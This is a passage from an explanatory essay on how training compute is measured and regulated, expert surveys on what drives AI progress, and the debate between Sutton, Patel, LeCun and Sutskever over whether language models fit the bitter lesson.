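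As evidence, she reports that the best score on a public leaderboard for models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. She also notes that Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters easily beats Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many. This second example is stronger evidence against size as a measure than against compute. Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion, so by the 6ND rule Falcon used only about five times as much compute. Compute still ranks the two models in the wrong order, but by a much smaller margin than parameter count does.

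Hooker is more convincing about the rules for counting compute. A developer can further train another company's released model, or combine several models in one product, and the laws she examined didn't make clear whose compute to include. She also asks how to count mixtures of experts. If a regulator counted all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters instead of only the active ones, as Mertens and colleagues apparently did, the model's calculated training compute would rise from a third of the European threshold to about six times that threshold.

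Developers may also be able to design around a threshold. Biden's order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequences, such as DNA. Hooker points out that a developer could avoid it by keeping such sequences below half of the training data. The threshold could also catch the wrong models. The protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it by a factor of six but was not obviously more dangerous than its predecessors.

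She proposes a threshold that moves automatically with the models released each year, for example by selecting a top percentile, and an index combining several measures of risk. A moving threshold would limit the regulator's workload. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. Epoch AI expects between 61 and 528 models above 10^26 by 2030, depending mainly on investment. But a percentile only measures how a model compares with others, so if better methods make ordinary models dangerous, most of them will still be below the threshold.

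Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay overlooks the limited role of thresholds in the actual laws. They agree that the thresholds need updating but point out that it is unclear whether to raise or lower them. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because a given capability takes less compute. But better algorithms also let smaller companies build powerful models, so a lower threshold would cover many more developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute for a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million at 2024 rental prices, which is already within reach of a well-funded start-up.

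### Counting everything

Counting only the final run leaves out a lot, but each addition to the count makes the figure harder to measure.

| Compute added to the count | Problem it addresses | What the count would then require |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training | Large gains from small later runs | Records of all later training |
| Teachers, generated data and reward models | Students that look too efficient | Records from other companies and a rule for dividing shared compute |
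| Experiments | Better methods that cost compute to find | Company-wide records and a way to assign experiments to models |
| Inference | Different results from one trained model | A standard budget for each answer |

For many developers, experiments would add the most to the count. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* cites media reports that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute that year, so a $200 million pre-training run would be 4% of the total. Epoch AI also found more broadly that final runs take a minority of spending on research and development compute, based on figures that emerged after the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai went public.

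Counting the compute used for experiments would probably put GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 back in the expected order. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was projected to rise to about $9 billion in 2025. But if a company's total grows every year, this measure would rank its models mostly by release date, and it could not separate a flagship model from a small one released the same month. Competitors would complicate the measure further, because they can adopt a published method without repeating the experiments behind it.

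Adding the inference compute for one answer to a model's training compute would change the total very little, because training takes so much more. This is true even of a very long answer, although the extra reasoning might determine whether the answer is right. Adding the compute for every answer the model has ever given would be worse, since popular models would then seem to become more capable every day.

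An operation used to run a model, or to train it to reason, can apparently improve performance much more than one used in pre-training. A better count would weight each kind of operation, but researchers would have to derive the weights from measured performance, which the compute figure was supposed to stand in for. Effective compute has the same problem. Heim and Koessler note that researchers haven't agreed on which test to base it on, or whether to test a model before or after its later training. Regulators couldn't know the figure before a training run, and publishing it could reveal how good a company's methods are. Heim and Koessler recommend effective compute for companies' internal use, but not yet for regulation.

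Company-wide compute totals are more useful for rules that apply to companies. Researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind suggest regulating whole organisations as one alternative, which would avoid having to divide compute among models. A government could check a developer's reported total against its chip purchases and electricity use, but it would still have to test individual models to find out which were dangerous.

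## What researchers judge, and whether language models bear out the lesson

Researchers' opinions are also evidence on how much compute matters. AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, first asked about it in 2016. It contacted authors from two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 of them (21%) replied, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

In its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), AI Impacts told respondents that the cost of computing hardware had fallen 20-fold in ten years, then asked how much less progress AI would have made if the cost had fallen only 5-fold. The median answer was 50%. The survey included similar questions about four other inputs, and AI Impacts repeated all five in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

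| Input | Imagined change | Median loss of progress, 2016 | Median loss of progress, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost | 5-fold fall instead of 20-fold | 50% | 60% |
| Algorithms | Half as much progress | 50% | 50% |
| Training data | Half as much effort | 40% | 50% |
| Funding | Half as much | 40% | 35% |
| Researchers | Half as much effort | 30% | 25% |

Researchers rated hardware level with algorithms as a driver of AI progress in 2016, and ahead of every other input in 2022. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that hardware came first again in 2023, but algorithms had dropped to the bottom alongside researcher effort. The answers for the five inputs were fairly close, which they think counts against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver of progress.

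The ranking depends partly on how AI Impacts asked the questions. The imagined change in hardware was larger than the others. If hardware had become only 5 times cheaper, a laboratory with the same budget would have ended the decade with a quarter of the computing power it did, whereas halving its budget would have left it with half. The example answers also differed, and people who are unsure tend to stay near numbers they have just read. The hardware question offered 75% and 20% as examples, the researcher question offered 50% and 20%, the training data and funding questions offered only 20%, and the algorithm question offered none.

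A median of 50% is also surprisingly high. If progress depended only on the logarithm of computing power per dollar, a 5-fold fall in cost would have produced log 5/log 20, or 54%, of the actual progress, a loss of 46%. The typical respondent therefore gave roughly the answer we would expect from someone who thought cheaper hardware was the only cause of progress. The typical answer for algorithms was just as high. Both answers can be right if each input is worth little without the other, but then the medians, which add up to 210% in 2016, are not shares of the credit.

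Heim's impression in *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) was that experts considered compute at least as important as data and algorithms. The surveys are compatible with this, but they don't test whether training compute tracks progress better than other inputs. Their questions were about hardware prices, while most of the recent growth in training compute came from higher spending.

### How far to trust the surveys

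Only 59 to 71 people answered each of these questions in 2016, so a difference of 10 points between two medians could be due to chance. In 2023, more people than expected answered 0% or 100%, and Grace and colleagues suspect that some had misunderstood the question. Even careful respondents had to guess, because nobody can observe a decade in which hardware improved more slowly.

Small changes in a question's wording can shift survey answers a great deal. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, which is nearly the same event, the date moved to 2098.

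The sample could also be skewed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the latest survey, according to Portfolio, because these companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws on. These staff have the most experience with very large training runs. However, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in the peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), found that most groups they could compare had responded at similar rates.

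The surveys are good evidence that researchers don't credit progress to compute alone. They are poor evidence about the size of its contribution.

### Twenty years of computer-vision papers

Publications show what researchers worked on, which may differ from what they say in a survey. In *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, Yousefi and Collins (2024) used large language models to score titles and abstracts from two decades of CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. The scores measured how closely each paper followed Sutton's principles, such as learning features instead of engineering them, preferring general methods to specific ones, and scaling with computation. Yousefi and Collins found a shift towards general-purpose learning and greater use of computation.

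This agrees with the history of the field since AlexNet, but abstracts are a weak basis for judging methods. Authors use them to advertise what is new and fashionable. An abstract may say that a network learns everything from data, while the body of the paper describes hand-chosen image transformations and a training objective designed for one task. Abstracts also rarely state how much compute the authors used. Another problem is that the language models that did the scoring were probably trained on Sutton's essay and many discussions of it, so they may have given recent papers high scores for their vocabulary.

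Even perfect scores would show only that researchers adopted general methods, not that those methods worked better. A stronger study would classify the full methods sections, have people check a sample, and compare the results with benchmark performance at known levels of compute.

### Sutton's case against language models

Many people see language models as the clearest success of the bitter lesson. Programmers once wrote separate systems for translation, summarising and answering questions, each with its own rules and dictionaries. Now a single kind of network does all three after learning to predict text, and it improved greatly as developers increased compute. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes an example of the older approach, a 1970s tool for diagnosing bacterial infections. Researchers built it from hundreds of if-then rules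 collected from doctors, so it lacked any expertise the doctors couldn't put into words.

In *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Patel put this view to Sutton. Sutton agreed that language models use massive computation, but said they are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. If they do, language models would be another example of a knowledge-based approach that was overtaken.

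Sutton uses "experience" to mean that a system does something, observes what happens and adjusts. A language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, which he distinguishes from learning what would happen. Patel objected that a model can predict how a user will reply. Sutton answered that the model doesn't change if the reply differs from its prediction.

Sutton also thinks language models lack a goal. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, so the system can test what it believes. He sees no equivalent in predicting text. Because a guess needs something to check it against, he rejects the idea that human text gives a model a useful first guess about the world.

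This objection is much weaker for models that have also had reasoning training. Patel mentioned the language models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where a proof is either right or wrong. Sutton accepted that such a model has a goal in a sense, but regarded mathematics as a special case. A system can calculate the consequences of mathematical assumptions, but it has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world by observing them.

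### The era of experience

Sutton and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, had set out the alternative a few months earlier in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that developers have nearly exhausted the best human data, and that imitation can't produce discoveries beyond what people already know. They want agents that learn over months or years instead of in short conversations, act through more than text, and plan with their own predictions. They also want rewards to come from measured results. A health assistant, for example, might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep instead of a person's opinion of whether its advice sounded sensible.

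One of their main examples is AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving mathematical theorems. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs, so its own experience produced about a thousand times as much data as people had supplied. The example also fits poorly with what Sutton told Patel, that starting from human knowledge and then adding a scalable method has always turned out badly in practice. He speculated that this happens because researchers become committed to the human knowledge and don't move on. DeepMind's Go team did move on, replacing human games with self-play within two years.

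Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. Its name echoes OaK, a design Sutton presented in 2025. *The OaK Architecture* (2025), from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), describes the design as model-based reinforcement learning in which every part keeps learning. The system learns a separate step size for each weight and continually creates new abstractions from what it observes.

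In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the founders base their plan on what they call the big world hypothesis. They think the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that whatever an agent learns is an approximation it must keep updating. They call synthetic data "a big mistake" because a simulator contains only a simplified world. This position is stricter than Sutton's examples of chess and Go suggest, because those games can be simulated exactly.

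A network that keeps learning tends to lose old skills as it acquires new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton considers it "totally curable" with ideas from an algorithm he helped develop, which repeatedly resets a small share of little-used units so the network can keep learning. He estimates that language models are about a quarter of intelligence. It is unclear what that fraction measures, but it is milder than the "dead end" in the subtitle of Patel's interview.

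In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel restates the argument in terms of compute. Most of a language model's compute goes into running it for users, during which it learns nothing. If the lesson is to find methods that make good use of compute, this is an enormous waste. Even reinforcement learning usually takes place in environments people have built to teach particular skills.

### Is text human knowledge?

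One reply to Sutton is that learning from text is different from writing knowledge into a program. Developers don't write rules into a language model for which words are verbs or how a negotiation works. The same training procedure works on English, computer code or DNA sequences, and developers don't have to understand the patterns it finds. On this view, text is data, and Sutton's lesson was only about hand-written rules.

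Sutton's examples support the reply. The winning speech recognisers learned from recordings that people had transcribed, and AlexNet learned from more than a million images that people had labelled. If learning from human-made data counts as relying on human knowledge, two of the four cases in his essay are no longer clear victories for general methods.

Sutton could answer that the lesson is about which methods rely less on human knowledge than others. Learning from labelled images needs less human knowledge than writing edge detectors by hand, and learning from experience needs less than either. A method can therefore do better than one alternative and worse than another. Language models have arguably moved back towards relying on human knowledge, since developers now pay experts to write examples for one skill after another.

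This part of the dispute is about what "human knowledge" means. Language models are a success for the lesson if the term is defined narrowly, but a hybrid if it is defined broadly. Neither definition can be used to predict how good the models will become.

### Text as a starting point

Patel's main reply is that imitation and experience work together. He doesn't think reinforcement learning alone could have trained a model to win a mathematics medal or write a whole application, because the model would hardly ever have succeeded by chance.

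As a simplified example, suppose a task has 20 steps with 10 options at each, and the system gets a reward only if every step is right. A system that guesses at random succeeds on average once in 10^20 attempts. One that has learned from text to get each step right 80% of the time succeeds in 0.8^20, or 1.2%, of attempts, so it needs about 87 attempts on average to get its first reward.

Patel also points out that a model learns very little from a reward given at the end of an attempt, even if the attempt is tens of thousands of tokens long. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most 1 bit, and on average only 0.08 bits if the model succeeds one time in a hundred. Pre-training, by contrast, corrects the model at every token. Animals don't depend on rare rewards either, because they learn from everything they observe. OaK would do this by learning to predict what follows each action, and Patel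 agrees that current language models have no equivalent that works while they are being used.

Patel compares human data to fossil fuel, an analogy he borrows from Sutskever. The supply is limited, but an economy could not have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels without it. His other example is AlphaGo, which started from human games and still became superhuman. AlphaZero started without human games and was even better. Patel concludes that human data does no harm at large scale but stops helping much.

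Experiments give mixed evidence on whether starting from human games helps later learning. AlphaGo Master used nearly the same network and learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, and it lost heavily to AlphaGo Zero. The human games may not have been the reason, because Master also used hand-designed features. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, models that had seen more human games improved faster during later reinforcement learning, which favours Patel's view. But those experiments were small, and Sutton's prediction is about learning from much more experience.

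### Sutskever, LeCun and the results of 2026

Other prominent researchers besides Sutton doubt the present approach. Transformer quotes Sutskever, who calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and says the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". It also quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025: "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs."

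LeCun wants systems with a world model, an internal account of how the world responds to actions. His design, JEPA, predicts an abstract summary of what comes next, while a language model predicts the next word. To predict a street scene, JEPA could represent an approaching car and ignore how individual leaves move. Meta's V-JEPA 2 let a robot move objects it had never seen, though Transformer notes that such planning still works only for fairly short, specific tasks.

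LeCun and Sutton both want agents that learn from the consequences of their actions, but LeCun's system would first learn a great deal by passively watching and listening. Even if both are right that language models are insufficient, they may not both be right about the remedy.

A small poll suggests that many researchers share these doubts. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had written AI papers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, needs a fundamental breakthrough according to 52.4% of them, while 19.4% thought current methods are enough. With so few respondents, the first figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points even if the sample was random. The answers also seem inconsistent.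 More respondents said AGI already exists (22.3%) than said current methods are enough, so at least three people must believe it exists without being sure that current methods can produce it.

Language models show no sign of a general plateau in 2026, so predictions that they would stall by now were wrong. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index has kept rising, and Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

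In these statements, LeCun and Sutskever say that scale alone is not enough, but they do not make that prediction. No leading developer has relied on scale alone. Models without reasoning training have risen less than half as fast on the same index. Much of the recent progress therefore required a new training method as well as more compute, which is roughly what Sutskever means by research with big computers. Reasoning training also follows the bitter lesson, since it is a general method that improves with computation.

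The results are stronger evidence against the claim that a model can't learn after training. In Fox and colleagues' NetHack experiments, a searchable log of earlier games helped agents do better, although their parameters never changed. Writing notes is a limited form of learning if the agent has to look everything up again, but that limit may not matter to a user.

Language models still learn much less efficiently than people. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language before adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He rejects the explanation that sight and sound make up the difference, because blind and deaf people are just as intelligent with much less sensory input. But he also notes that developers can tolerate the inefficiency, since they train a model once and use it in billions of sessions. This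 works for tasks common enough to prepare for, but less well for jobs that bring new problems every day. Nobody knows how much human work is of that kind.

### What would decide the prediction

Patel concedes to Sutton that a method starting without human knowledge will probably beat everything else eventually. But he thinks language models could reach general intelligence first and then help build their successor, while Sutton thinks they are the wrong place to start.

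Researchers could test this by training the same agent twice, once starting from a model trained on text and once from random parameters. Both versions would have the same goals and surroundings and keep learning during use. The tasks would need answers that no text contains, such as how to operate an unfamiliar machine. Researchers would then increase the compute for learning from experience at least a thousandfold, and count the text training as part of the text-trained version's compute budget.

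Sutton would be right if the agent without text caught up with the agent that had it and then did better. Patel would be right if the agent without text never earned enough rewards to start learning, or stayed behind at every budget. Both sides would have to agree on the terms beforehand, as in any fair test of the lesson.

Agents that learn only from experience can't yet be compared directly with the best language models, because none has as wide a range of abilities. Transformer describes some of the alternatives to scaling as still largely theoretical.
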